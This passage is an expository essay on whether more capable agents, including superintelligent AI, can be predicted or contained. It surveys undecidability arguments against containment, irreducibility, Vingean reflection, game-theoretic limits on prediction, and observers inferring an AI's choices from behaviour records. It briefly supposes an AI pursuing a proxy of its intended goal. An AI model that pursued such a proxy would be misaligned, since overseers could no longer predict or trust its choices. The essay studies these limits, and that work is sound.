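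This leaves open what anyone can find out about one particular program. Either the program stops or it doesn't, so one of two trivial programs, "print yes" and "print no", gives the right answer, and people often know which. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) settled the question for 181,385,789 Turing machines, which are simple idealised computers, with five internal states each. The longest-running machine that stops takes 47,176,870 steps. A computer has checked the whole proof.

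*Turing machines deciders, part I* (Blanchard, Deka and colleagues, 2025) describes some of the same collaboration's other methods. Each "decider" recognises one type of endless behaviour and returns "halts", "doesn't halt" or "unknown" for a given machine. Turing's theorem allows this because it rules out only a program that is always right and never returns "unknown".

Rice's theorem extends Turing's result from stopping to behaviour in general. If a property depends only on what a program computes, and some programs have it while others don't, no program can decide in every case whether a given program has it. The theorem doesn't apply to properties of a program's text, such as its length, or to questions with a time limit. Running a program for a thousand steps, for example, shows whether it stops within a thousand steps.

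Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, applied these ideas to the question of whether a superintelligent machine will harm people. The paper appeared in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2021. Its main proof has four steps:

1. Suppose a checker can tell, for every program and input, whether running the program will harm people.
2. Take any program T and input I, and write a new program that runs T on I and, if T stops, does something harmful.
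3. Running T by itself harms nobody, so the new program does harm exactly when T stops.
4. The checker could therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

This proof is correct, but it would work just as well with "prints the word hello" in place of "harms people". It shows that no checker can handle every possible program, and most possible programs have nothing to do with superintelligence. Yampolskiy made the same point in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), where he wrote that Alfonseca and colleagues prove their result "only for arbitrary programs".

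To apply the proof to a superintelligence, they assume that it can run any program, that any program might be part of its input, and that its instructions include at least one that harms people. These assumptions do mean that the question can be undecidable for a single machine across all its possible inputs. But an ordinary laptop can also run any program, given enough memory, so the first assumption doesn't distinguish intelligent machines from others. And a machine that can run a program and can do harm won't necessarily do harm whenever the program stops. The proof needs a machine that would carry out the instructions in step 2 if given them.

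The result is also less of an obstacle to containment than the title suggests. Alfonseca and colleagues count a machine as containable only if a control strategy stops it when there is reason to predict harm and otherwise lets it run. A cautious checker, modelled on the three-answer deciders, could block every program it can't prove harmless. It would also block some harmless programs, which is a drawback, but the theorem doesn't rule out such a checker. The designers can also choose which program to write. Alfonseca and colleagues reply that formal verification, which proves that a program meets its specification, works only for very restricted programs, whereas a superintelligence will use a fully general programming language and take the state of the world as its input. This is a serious practical objection, but it doesn't follow from undecidability, since many programs written in fully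 general languages obviously stop.

To show how hard the problem is, the 2016 paper pointed out that about 40 five-state Turing machines had still not been analysed. Blanchard and colleagues have since analysed all of them. Alfonseca and colleagues are no doubt right that a superintelligent machine would be far harder to analyse than a five-state one. But their theorem doesn't rule out knowing whether a particular superintelligence will do harm, and it gives no reason to think that people will underestimate the danger rather than overestimate it.

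### When running a process is the quickest way to know

Most agents have to act by some deadline. If an agent must decide within T steps, anyone with a copy of it can learn its decision by running the copy for T steps, so undecidability is no longer an issue. The remaining question is whether the decision can be predicted faster than by running the copy.

The physicist Seth Lloyd applied the time hierarchy theorem to prediction in *A Turing test for free will* (Lloyd, 2013). By this theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in the 1960s, computers can solve strictly more problems if they have sufficiently more time. Many results about which problems are hard depend on unproved conjectures, but this one doesn't, so no new algorithm can overturn it.

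Lloyd considers deciders that answer yes or no, and counts silence at the deadline as no. For example, a dog that has not decided to flee by the deadline will fight. Suppose one general method could predict every such decider within the time T that the decider itself has. Someone could then build a decider that reads a description of a decider, uses the method to predict that decider's answer, and gives the opposite. Given its own description, it would have to give the opposite of its own answer, which is impossible. So any general method must sometimes take longer than the decider takes to decide. Lloyd says a general method could predict every decider in roughly the square of T.

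Lloyd also writes that predicting our decisions takes, on average, at least as much computation as we put into making them. The theorem doesn't support this, because it applies to methods that work for every decider and shows only that they are slow in some cases. If a committee deliberates for a year over every application and always refuses, a clerk who has noticed this can predict the next decision at once.

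Some processes may have no such shortcut. A process is computationally irreducible if nobody can find its detailed outcome faster than by running it. The physicist Stephen Wolfram proposed that irreducibility is common in nature and explains why complex systems are difficult to model. He drew on experiments with cellular automata, rows of cells that all update together by a fixed rule. In the simplest type, each cell is 0 or 1, and its next value depends on its present value and those of its two neighbours. A rule sets the next value for each of the eight combinations these three cells can have, so there are 2^8 = 256 possible rules.

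In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld (2004) tried to find simplified versions of all 256 elementary cellular automata. They grouped neighbouring cells into blocks, threw away some of the information about each block, and looked for a new rule that the blocks obeyed. Running the original rule and then simplifying had to give exactly the same result as simplifying first and then running the new rule. They succeeded with 240, and didn't know whether the other 16 were impossible to simplify or only needed more computing power.

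Rule 146, for example, produces a pattern that looks random. Israeli and Goldenfeld divided the row into blocks of three cells and recorded only whether all three cells in each block were 1. A block is all 1s only if it and the blocks on either side were all 1s three steps earlier. A run of five all-1 blocks therefore shrinks to three, then to one, and then disappears. Anyone can predict this shrinking without being able to predict the rest of the pattern.

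Israeli and Goldenfeld have less evidence about irreducible processes than about complicated ones. Nobody had proved that rule 146 is irreducible. Of the 256 rules, only rule 110, which can carry out any computation, had such a proof. Its simplified version is accurate but trivial, because it captures only the fact that the string 01010 never appears after the starting row. Israeli and Goldenfeld also construct an example in which each cell holds a letter and a digit. The letters follow rule 110 and the digits follow a simple rule, so one can predict the digits forever while ignoring the letters. These examples show that a process can be irreducible in its details and still allow coarse-grained prediction, but they don't show that useful coarse-grained predictions usually exist.

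Physicists can often predict how a system behaves as a whole without being able to predict each of its parts. *Prediction* (2010) gives the example of the roughly 10^25 air molecules in an office. Each molecule becomes unpredictable after a few collisions, but the temperature of the room is easy to predict because the differences between molecules average out.

The forecast that Deep Blue will beat a club player is also coarse-grained, but it works because Deep Blue steers towards a win from almost any position it reaches. The moves in a chess game don't average out, since a single one can decide the result.

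### Whether approximations can be judged in advance

Deep Blue's record is evidence about chess. For a problem that no system has attempted, there is no record, and Genewein and colleagues give a reason to doubt that forecasters can always calculate how well a very capable system could do. Where exact solutions are out of reach, even a superintelligence will have to rely on approximations. They suggest that for many problems of interest, finding out how good an approximation one can get for a given amount of computation may itself be irreducible, so the only way to know would be to find the approximations and run them.

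Genewein and colleagues' best-understood example is data compression. Below a certain length, programs can reproduce a string only with errors. For a given string, nobody can work out in advance how many errors there will be, or how many useful levels of compression there are. The only way to find out is to run all the programs, starting with the shortest. Since a system that compresses well can also predict well, Genewein and colleagues conclude that even an ideal AI has this limit.

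Unlike the diagonal arguments, this one concerns results and levels of ability, which weaker predictors can usually forecast well. It also applies to the capable system itself, which may not know how well it will do at a new problem before trying. But Genewein and colleagues establish it only for completely general compression. They suggest it may hold for other problems, though there are certainly exceptions. Since the 1970s, computer scientists have had a fast method for planning a round trip through any set of towns on a map, with a proof that the trip is never more than 50 per cent longer than the shortest one. Genewein and colleagues do not conclude that a superintelligence's abilities are fundamentally unpredictable. They recommend relying first on measurement, including extrapolation from how performance has improved with scale, and using theory to supplement it.

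If they are right, someone who estimates a system's performance from theory alone could underestimate it, because proofs about exact solutions can make a task look harder than it is in practice. The same forecaster could also overestimate it by assuming that a good approximation must exist.

### Machines that reason about better machines

An AI system that designs a successor better than itself at choosing actions can't check each of the successor's actions in advance. The AI researchers Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares called this problem Vingean reflection in a 2015 paper of the same name. The designer has to trust the successor for general reasons, for example that it takes only actions it has proved safe.

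Mathematical logic makes this difficult. Suppose that both machines use the same axioms. To trust the successor's proofs in general, the designer would have to prove that if the successor can prove an action safe, then the action is safe. A 1955 theorem by the logician Martin Löb shows that a consistent system of this kind can prove that statement about a given action only if it can already prove that the action is safe. The designer must therefore check the actions one by one. It can trust a successor that uses weaker axioms, but each later successor would then need weaker axioms than the one before.

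This obstacle applies to any reasoner that insists on proof. A machine can still be confident in its successor for other reasons, as people are confident in arithmetic even though arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. Fallenstein and Soares treated the proof-based agents as simplified models, and a practical system would presumably also rely on tests and probabilities.

Legg found a related limit on what anyone can prove about powerful predictors. Some predictors can learn every sequence of complexity up to n, but for any consistent set of axioms, once n is large enough, nobody can use those axioms to prove that a specific predictor does so. If such proofs existed for a very large n, a short program could search through all proofs, find one, and print the predictor it was about. But that predictor must have a complexity of about n, and a short program can't print something so complex.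 Legg put the threshold at around 1,000 bits for reasonable choices of axioms. A machine could therefore build a successor that predicts this well without being able to prove that it does.

Idealised agents also have trouble predicting their equals. AIXI, a mathematical model of a perfectly general agent, considers every environment that a computer could simulate. But AIXI itself is not computable, so it can't consider an environment that contains another AIXI. Genewein and colleagues report that a 2025 extension of the theory deals with this by letting agents reason about environments that include other agents like themselves.

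In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch argues against the idea that superior minds are beyond our understanding. He describes humans as universal explainers, able in principle to understand anything that can be understood. In his view, a more advanced mind could differ from ours only in speed and memory, and people can add to both with technology. If Deutsch is right, Vinge's comparison with a goldfish fails, because a goldfish is not a universal explainer. Given enough time, people could then follow any strategy once someone explained it to them, so strong cognitive uncontainability could only be temporary.

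Alfonseca and colleagues quote Turing's remark that anyone who has something to write with and follows instructions strictly is "in effect a universal machine". Such a person could carry out any computation that a superintelligence can, but might not understand it. A patient clerk could work through Deep Blue's program by hand and still not know why it chose a particular move. Deutsch's claim is about explanation, and no theorem like Turing's shows that one mind can come to understand whatever another can explain.

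Even if the claim is true, it is little help to someone who has to predict a more capable agent before it acts. Vinge imagined a mind that thinks a million times faster than its keepers, who would need more than eleven days to follow one second of its thought. A large enough difference in memory can be just as decisive. In the game Makarov studied, the players differ only in how many states they have, yet a player with about 2^n states can beat any opponent with n states in all but finitely many rounds.

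## Predicting an agent from its past behaviour

The game in Makarov's study is known as matching pennies, and his players were machines with limited memory. Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, removed that limit and let the players watch each other forever. They proved that if two perfectly rational players are unsure of each other's payoffs, at least one will almost certainly never learn to predict the other.

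Suppose Ann and Ben each turn a penny to heads or tails once a day. Ben pays Ann a dollar if the pennies match, and Ann pays Ben a dollar if they differ. If both know these rules, the only stable way to play is for each to choose at random with equal chances. Neither can then predict the other's next choice, but each can predict the probabilities exactly, which is all Foster and Young require of a good predictor.

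Now suppose that the prizes are snacks. If both pennies show heads, Ben buys Ann an ice cream, and if both show tails, he buys her a milkshake. If Ann shows heads and Ben tails, she buys him a cola, and if she shows tails and he heads, she buys him a bag of crisps. Each player knows their own tastes but not the other's. For the first ten days Ben has alternated between tails and heads, ending with heads. Ann may predict tails for day eleven and so show tails to match him. But if Ben is also a good predictor, he will foresee this and show heads, making her prediction wrong. Any other confident prediction fails for the same reason.

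Both players can be right only if at least one of them chooses at random, and a perfectly rational player does that only when both options are worth exactly the same. Suppose Ben values the crisps at 1 and the cola at 4, and buying an ice cream costs him 2 and a milkshake 3. If he thinks Ann will show heads with probability p, showing heads is worth an average of (1 − p) − 2p = 1 − 3p to him, and showing tails is worth 4p − 3(1 − p) = 7p − 3. These are equal only if p is exactly 0.4. He will certainly show heads if p is 0.399 and tails if it is 0.401.

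After ten days there are about a million (4^10) possible records of play, so Ben's way of learning can produce at most that many values of p. His tastes could put the break-even point at any real number within some range, so the chance that it equals one of those values is zero. The same is true of Ann, and of every later day. So neither player ever chooses at random, and on any day at least one of them predicts badly. For example, Ann may think Ben could well show heads when he is certain to show tails.

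This argument, a version of which the economist James Jordan used in 1993, covers players who think only about the current day. Patient players are harder to analyse because they might choose a worse option today to influence what happens later. Foster and Young's proof for patient players starts with a strategy available to both: either can roughly break even by tossing a coin every day. One player's winnings are roughly the other's losses, so if both predict well, neither can expect much profit. But if Ann were almost certain to show tails, Ben would foresee it, win that day, and keep the profit by tossing a coin from then on. Good predictions would therefore require both players to choose at random for many days in a row, and almost no combination of tastes makes them willing to do so.

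The theorem has these conditions:

- There are two players with finitely many actions, and one player's gain is the other's loss. In every equilibrium of the game, both players choose each of their actions some of the time.
- Before play begins, chance adds a small amount to each payoff, drawn from a continuous range. Both players know the range, but each learns only their own payoffs.
- Both players are perfectly rational, and value future payoffs less than present ones, by any amount.
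- Each predicts the other only from the actions they have both seen. They may use any learning rule and start with any beliefs.

A player learns to predict if the average squared difference between the forecast probabilities and the true ones shrinks to zero, which allows for occasional bad forecasts. For almost all payoffs, at least one player never learns to predict, with probability one. Foster and Young also extend a weaker form of the result to games of every size. If the random additions to the payoffs are normally distributed, they have some chance of turning any game into one that resembles matching pennies, so prediction has some chance of failing.

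The requirement of perfect rationality matters a good deal, because a player who didn't mind losing a trivial amount could choose at random whenever two options were nearly equal, and the other player might then get the probabilities about right. Foster and Young also point out that an outside observer may see regularities that don't help the players. If each player always responds to how often the other has shown heads so far, the long-run shares of heads and tails approach their equilibrium values. The observer can forecast the totals for the year, although the players keep mispredicting each other from day to day.

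Ann and Ben may be equally good at the game, so the failure doesn't come from a gap in ability. Ann also isn't overestimating or underestimating Ben when she expects heads and he shows tails. The players do tend to be too optimistic about their own winnings. Each can roughly break even by flipping a coin, so neither ever expects to lose much. If either expects a sizeable profit, then together they expect more than there is to win, and at least one of them is underestimating how well the other will do. Either player can make this mistake, including the better one.

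### Beliefs that include the truth

*Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) proves that in a game repeated forever, players who update their beliefs by Bayes' rule will eventually predict each other accurately if their initial beliefs are compatible with the strategies actually in use. Beliefs meet this condition if each player gives the other's real strategy some positive probability, however small, which game theorists call a grain of truth. Play then comes to resemble a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing only their own strategy.

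The condition is easy to violate. Suppose that Ann and Ben each assume that the other shows heads with some fixed probability, and at first consider every probability equally likely. Their forecasts then follow Laplace's rule. Ben has shown heads on five of the ten days, so Ann gives him a 6/12 probability of showing heads next. Ann has shown heads on six, so Ben gives her 7/12, or about 0.58. That is above his break-even point of 0.4, so he will certainly show tails, and Ann's forecast is off by 0.5. More days won't help, because each player goes on choosing heads for certain on some days and tails for certain on others, while both assume that the other uses the same probability every day.

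The condition can hold in other games. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, describe players who consider only strategies of one kind: cooperate until a certain day, which may never come, or until the other defects, and then defect forever. Whatever probabilities a player gives to these strategies, the best response is another strategy of the same kind, so each player has given some weight to what the other will do. They end up either cooperating forever or both defecting from some day on. This can fail if the players also consider "cooperate first, then copy the other's last move", because the best response may then be a strategy that neither considered.

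The economist John Nachbar argued that this is the usual situation. A player can't prepare for every strategy, because a diagonal argument shows that for any method of prediction, some strategy always defeats it. Players must therefore limit the strategies they expect, for example to those a program of a certain length can carry out. They can learn to predict all of these. But *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (Nachbar 1996) showed that making the best use of that ability takes a strategy too complicated to be on the list. In the published version, Nachbar (1997) concludes that if both players reason this way, each will do something the other had completely ruled out.

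The reason is clearest in matching pennies. If Ann's strategy doesn't involve chance, Ben has a strategy that beats it every day, by showing the opposite of what she will show. Since Ann could break even by flipping a coin, her strategy can be her best choice only if she is convinced that Ben won't use the one that beats it. But Ben's strategy is hardly more complicated than Ann's, so if hers is on the list of strategies that people consider normal, his should be too. Ann therefore can't both choose her best strategy from the list and be able to learn every strategy on it.

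Nachbar's theorem requires that the list treat both players and all actions alike, and that it include some non-random strategies. It holds for matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors however patient the players are, and for many other games if the players are impatient enough. He claimed only that caution alone can't guarantee successful prediction, not that prediction is likely to fail. Nachbar generalised the result in *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (2003).

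Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, replied that Nachbar's requirement is too strong, because players need to be able to learn only the strategies on the list that would be optimal to play. Under this weaker requirement, rational players can learn to predict each other in an important class of games that includes coordination games, where players gain by making compatible choices. Someone trying to meet a friend, for example, wants the friend to guess correctly where they will go. How well people can predict an agent from its past behaviour therefore depends partly on whether the agent gains or loses when others predict it.

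### Players that consult the same oracle

For over twenty years, researchers knew only small examples of beliefs that meet Kalai and Lehrer's condition. A large example must handle players who reason about each other. If Ann predicts Ben by simulating him, and Ben predicts Ann by simulating her, then Ann's simulation of Ben must include his simulation of her, and so on, so neither player ever finishes.

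*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) avoids this loop with an imaginary device, an oracle that answers whether a given program will output 1 with more than a given probability. The program may itself consult the oracle. To prevent contradictions, the oracle may answer at random when the program's probability of outputting 1 is exactly the one in the question. For example, a program could ask whether it is more likely to output 1 or 0, and then output the opposite of the oracle's answer. If the oracle answers by tossing a fair coin, the program outputs 1 half the time, so neither answer is false.

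Leike and colleagues used such an oracle to construct a class of strategies that includes every strategy a computer can carry out and the best responses of players who expect their opponents to use strategies from the class. Players with these beliefs can therefore give some weight to what their equally sophisticated opponents will do. No computer can run the oracle exactly. A program can approximate its answers increasingly well, but nobody can tell at any point how good the current approximation is. Leike and colleagues call their results "purely theoretical".

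Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) found that the 2016 paper had not fully proved its answer to Kalai and Lehrer's problem, and supplied a proof in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*. If the players know the rules and their own payoffs, they will eventually play an approximate Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, players who care mostly about the present will end up choosing at random between heads and tails, with about equal probability.

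This doesn't contradict Foster and Young's theorem, which depends on payoffs that can be any real number in a range. Wyeth and colleagues allow only payoffs that a computer can calculate. Their oracle can also shift the players' beliefs just enough to make two options exactly equal in value, so rational players do choose at random. Nachbar's theorem doesn't apply because the class includes random strategies without their deterministic versions.

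The result depends on all the players using the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find this assumption hard to justify in general, though they speculate that it might be reasonable for members of a common culture. It would be even harder to defend for a person and an AI system that reasons in a very different way. The result shows that neither rationality nor mutual reasoning makes prediction impossible, but the players need some prior agreement about how to settle questions that reasoning alone leaves open.

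Even players with suitable beliefs can remain wrong about whatever they never try. In an example from Leike and colleagues, two players play matching pennies without knowing it. The first repeats heads, heads, tails, and wins when the pennies match. The second always shows heads, so the first wins two-thirds of the time. The first could win every time by always showing heads, and the second could do so by repeating tails, tails, heads. Each correctly predicts what will happen if it carries on as before, but each started out almost certain that any change in its habits would mean getting nothing ever again, so neither makes the change that would prove it wrong.

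Leike and colleagues solve this problem with Thompson sampling. From time to time, the player picks one of its hypotheses at random, favouring the more probable ones, and acts for a while as if it were true. The players then experiment enough that, with probability approaching one, their strategies become approximate best responses to each other. Someone who only watches an agent can't experiment in this way.

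### One record and two internal models

Bellot and colleagues ask what such an observer can learn from an unlimited record of an agent's decisions and their results. They assume that the agent always makes the best decision according to its internal model of the world, that this model is exactly right about the effects of each decision in the circumstances so far, and that the observer knows the agent's goal. These assumptions are generous, and the agent has no interest in avoiding prediction, but its behaviour still becomes difficult to predict when circumstances change.

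An agent is weakly predictable in a new situation if an observer can rule out at least one of its options, and strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all but one.

In their main example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, A and B. A patient's blood pressure is at level 0 or 1, and the patient either recovers or does not. There are five equally common types of patient, but nobody can tell them apart. The AI is then due to treat people who also take a second drug, which sets everyone's blood pressure to level 1. The table shows which treatments work for each type, first in the original circumstances and then according to two internal models that the AI might have.

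| Patient type | Original level | Works originally | Works at level 1, first model | Works at level 1, second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | B only | B only | B only |
| 2 | 0 | B only | neither | A only |
| 3 | 0 | A only | B only | A only |
| 4 | 1 | both | both | both |
| 5 | 0 | neither | B only | A only |

The two models give the same results for everything that has happened so far. In the original circumstances, treatment A works for two types out of five and B for three, so an AI with either model prefers B. When everyone is at level 1, the chance of recovery under the first model is 0.2 with A and 0.8 with B, so an AI with that model will keep choosing B. Under the second model, the chances are 0.8 with A and 0.4 with B, so an AI with that model will switch to A. Watching the AI treat the original patients therefore can't show whether it will switch.

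The observer knows that the second drug changes nothing for types 1 and 4, because they were already at level 1. These types make up 40 per cent of patients. B works for all of them and A for half, which gives B a lead of 0.2. The record doesn't show how the other 60 per cent will respond, and they could shift the comparison by up to 0.6 either way. The AI might therefore consider B better by as much as 0.8, or A better by as much as 0.4.

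More generally, the observer can rule out one treatment only if another would work for more patients even if the second failed for everyone whose response is unknown and the first worked for all of them. In that case, B would work for 40 per cent of patients and A for 80 per cent, so the observer can't rule out A. If 90 per cent of patients had been at level 1 from the start, with B still working for all of them and A for half, B would work for at least 90 per cent of patients and A for at most 45 + 10 = 55 per cent. The observer could then be sure that the AI would choose B. With these success rates, the observer can rule out A only if more than two-thirds of patients were originally at level 1.

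A far more capable observer with the same record would be left with the same two models, because the record doesn't contain the information needed to choose between them. The agent can also be simple, since its whole model here fits into a table with five rows. The limit therefore applies to every reasoner, including an AI system that has to predict a person from records of their decisions.

The example also shows that an observer can either underestimate or overestimate an AI. In the original circumstances, 60 per cent of the AI's patients recovered, and an observer might expect this to continue. Bellot and colleagues treat the first model as the true one. If the AI has that model, 80 per cent of patients will recover, which is more than the observer expected. If the AI has the second model, it will choose A in the belief that 80 per cent will recover, but only 20 per cent will.

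### What knowledge of the internal model would add

According to Bellot and colleagues, the observer is uncertain because they don't know the agent's internal model. Someone who could inspect the whole model could work out the AI's choice in the new situation, given enough time, though they wouldn't need all of it. In the medical example, it would be enough to know which treatment the AI considers better, and by how much, for patients whose blood pressure the second drug has changed.

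Knowing only part of the model's structure helps too. The medical example is difficult because a patient's type affects both their blood pressure and their response to treatment, so patients originally at level 1 are not typical of the rest. Suppose the observer knew that the AI believes blood pressure is unrelated to type. The AI would then treat the patients already at level 1 as representative. It would expect B to work for everyone at that level and A for half, so it would choose B. Bellot and colleagues prove that the bounds also narrow under a weaker assumption, that the two are unrelated only among patients who share some other characteristic.

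The observer can also learn more by seeing the agent act competently in several settings. The bounds are at least as narrow as those from a single setting, and Bellot and colleagues show exactly how to combine the records. This is a reason to test a system under varied conditions as well as for longer under the same ones.

If the observer and the agent know only that something about blood pressure will change, the observer can't rule out any decision, whatever the record contains. Partial information about the change may not be enough either. In another version of the example, the AI will treat older patients, 90 per cent of whom are at level 1. The observer knows this figure but not its cause, and the method Bellot and colleagues use still can't rule out either treatment.

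The assumptions about the agent are also doubtful. If the AI's beliefs about the original patients may be slightly wrong, it could consider A better by as much as 0.55 instead of 0.4. The AI may also have learned to pursue something that only resembles recovery, such as its own idea of good health. If at least 90 per cent of the patients who recover also count as healthy by that standard, A could be better by up to 0.64. If the observer knows nothing about how the AI's goal relates to recovery, the observer can learn nothing from the record about what the AI will choose. A record of good results is therefore much less useful for prediction when nobody knows whether the agent was aiming at those results.

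Some of an agent's beliefs remain hidden even in familiar circumstances. Bellot and colleagues consider whether an AI thinks its decisions are fair, in the sense that a patient from one group would have done just as well had they belonged to another. This belief concerns something that never happens, since no patient is observed in both groups. Any record of the AI's behaviour is compatible both with an AI that considers its decisions perfectly fair and with one that considers them very unfair.

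## Options nobody thought of, and why missing them lowers estimates

In the medical example, the observer knew that the AI had only two treatments to choose from. Outside board games and clinical trials, anyone predicting what an agent will do usually has to think of its options too, and hardly anyone thinks of them all. The strongest argument that people underestimate more capable agents starts from this fact.

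### The best of a short list

Suppose a battery maker wants to know how far a rival could cut its costs. The company's engineers list every method they can think of, work out the saving from each, and take the largest saving as their estimate. If the rival could use all these methods and some others, its best method must save at least as much as the best one on the list. In symbols, let A be the set of the agent's options, S the part of A that the observer thinks of, and v(a) how well option a serves the agent's goal. Then

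max of v over S ≤ max of v over A.

The two sides are equal only if S contains an option as good as any in A. The estimate can therefore be too low but never too high, so averaging many such estimates won't cancel the errors.

*Ability and Expertise in Act Generation* (Engelmann and Gettys, 1983) makes the same point about people choosing for themselves. Experts can do no better than the best option they have thought of, however well they judge their options. The argument doesn't depend on the observer being human, so it also applies to a machine that estimates a more capable machine in this way.

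The argument assumes that the observer values each listed option correctly, that the agent will find and choose its best option, and that the agent can use everything on the list. If the engineers include a method that doesn't suit the rival's factory, for example, their estimate may be too high.

The size of the shortfall depends on how much the options differ in value. Suppose first that the values are random and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. On average, n random points divide the interval into n + 1 equal gaps, so the best of n options has an expected value of n/(n + 1), which is 0.90 for nine options and 0.99 for 99. An observer who thinks of a random nine of the agent's 99 options will miss the best one ten times out of eleven, but will underestimate the agent by only 0.09 on average.

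The shortfall is much larger if a few options are worth far more than the rest. In a Pareto distribution with exponent 2, the chance that an option is worth more than x is 1/x², for any x above 1. Among n options, about one will be worth more than √n, so the value of the best grows roughly with the square root of n. The best of ten options is worth about 5.7 on average and the best of 1,000 about 56, so having 100 times as many options makes the best one about ten times as valuable.

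How often observers miss an agent's best option does not by itself show how far they underestimate the agent. A chess game is worth at most one point, so a club player who expects the champion to score 0.99 can be too low by at most 0.01, even if he misses most of the champion's best moves. Profits from inventions have no such limit, and a few inventions earn far more than all the others, so missing one of those can make an estimate much too low.

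People don't think of options at random, either. If they tend to remember what has worked before, their lists will include more of the good options than a random sample would, so the shortfall will be smaller. The shortfall will be larger if everyone knows the same good options and competitors have already exploited them, because any remaining advantage must come from less familiar ones.

### Plans that look better than they are

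An observer who misjudges what plans are worth can also estimate too high, because the plan that looks best tends to be one the observer has overrated. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, showed that this happens even if the errors average out to zero for each plan. Suppose three projects are all worth 0, and an analyst estimates each with an independent, normally distributed error that has a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates will be 0.85 on average, so anyone who picks that project and believes the estimate will overvalue it by that much on average.

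The disappointment shrinks as the projects' true values move apart, because the project that looks best is then more likely to be the best. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, reported that it shrinks more slowly than their original simulation had shown. When each project is worth 1 more than the next, the analyst picks the best one 73 per cent of the time, but the average disappointment is 0.54, not the 0.22 they first printed. When the gap is 3, the average disappointment falls to 0.07.

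Missing options lowers an observer's estimate of an agent's best option, while errors in judging the options raise it, and either effect can be larger. Suppose the true values of an agent's 100 options follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the observer thinks of ten of them at random. The best of 100 has an average value of 2.51 and the best of ten 1.54, so an observer who judges perfectly will estimate 0.97 too low on average. If the observer's errors have a standard deviation of 1, the best-looking option will seem to have a value of 2.18 on average, which is still too low. If they have a standard deviation of 2, it will seem to have a value of 3.44, which is far too high. The estimate is right on average when the errors have a standard deviation of about 1.3.

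The agent may misjudge its options too. If its errors also have a standard deviation of 1, the plan it picks out of 100 will really be worth 1.77 on average. An observer who makes errors of the same size will expect 2.18, and so overestimate the agent even though the agent considers ten times as many options. The agent is still more capable, because the observer's own favourite plan would really be worth only 1.09 on average.

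Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian correction that treats a high estimate as partly due to luck and moves it towards the average. With errors of standard deviation 1, this halves every estimate in the example. The observer then expects 1.09, which is the right expectation for someone about to carry out the plan. However, 1.09 is a worse forecast of the agent's result than the uncorrected 2.18, whether the agent achieves 2.51 or 1.77. An observer who corrects for overrating plans should therefore also allow for plans they didn't think of.

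### Experiments with incomplete lists

People sometimes treat the most extreme case they know of as a limit. In 1962 the geographer Robert Kates observed that managers on flood plains seemed to worry about losses only up to the size of those from recent floods. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) discuss his finding in *Facts vs. Fears* alongside their 1978 experiment on cars that fail to start.

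The researchers gave 93 students a fault tree, a chart that sorted possible causes into six groups, such as battery and ignition problems, and a seventh category called "all other problems". The students estimated how many of every 100 failures came from each. Two other groups, of 29 and 26 students, saw charts that left out three of the six groups of causes. In the instructions, the researchers warned all the students that the chart probably didn't cover every possibility. A student who fully allowed for the missing causes would have added those causes' share to "all other problems". The researchers also gave one of the shortened charts to professional mechanics.

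| Who saw the shortened chart | Causes missing | "Other" on the full chart | "Other" with full allowance | "Other" as estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | starting system, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| Students | battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| Mechanics | starting system, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% |

The first group of students transferred only 16 per cent of the missing share to "other", and the second group 28 per cent. The mechanics, who had about 15 years' experience on average, transferred 41 per cent with the same causes missing as for the first group. Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive as the students, which seems a little harsh. Only 29 mechanics took part, but *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also reports that people who knew more about the subject made smaller errors,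 though they still didn't adjust fully.

Because the answers had to add up to 100, this experiment could show only that people gave the missing causes too small a share, not that they expected too few failures. A second study tested this more directly. People who saw a shortened chart gave a lower overall chance that a car would fail to start than people who saw the full one. People would make a similar mistake about an agent if they judged it less likely to succeed because their list left out some of the ways it could succeed.

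Forgetting may not fully explain these results. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, also tested explanations based on ambiguity and credibility. For instance, people might reasonably trust whoever drew the chart to have included the main causes, but that explanation can't apply to people who draw up the list themselves.

The psychologist Charles Gettys and his colleagues asked students at the University of Oklahoma to suggest ways to solve the university's parking shortage, with no time limit (Gettys, 1983, *Research and Theory on Predecision Processes*; journal version 1987). Raters scored the ideas, giving the best one 100. A typical student listed about eleven ideas, of which two or three scored above 45. The students' combined list had 25 ideas above that score, and more students would presumably have added others.

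In a follow-up, students typically estimated that they had missed about three good ideas. Paying them up to a dollar per idea made little difference. Gettys suggests that one failure of memory search explains both the short lists and the students' confidence in them, because the ideas they couldn't think of while making the list were also missing from their minds when they judged whether it was complete.

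But a student could miss most of the good ideas and still come fairly close to the value of the best one. In the first study, 63 per cent of students thought of a multi-storey car park, which scored 77.5 and had been in the student newspaper. Only 7 per cent thought of the top-scoring idea, better trolley and bus services. Someone who took the car park as the best the university could do would have been 22.5 points too low. This result is closer to the case of values spread evenly between 0 and 1 than to the Pareto case, but a scale with a fixed maximum could hardly have shown anything else.

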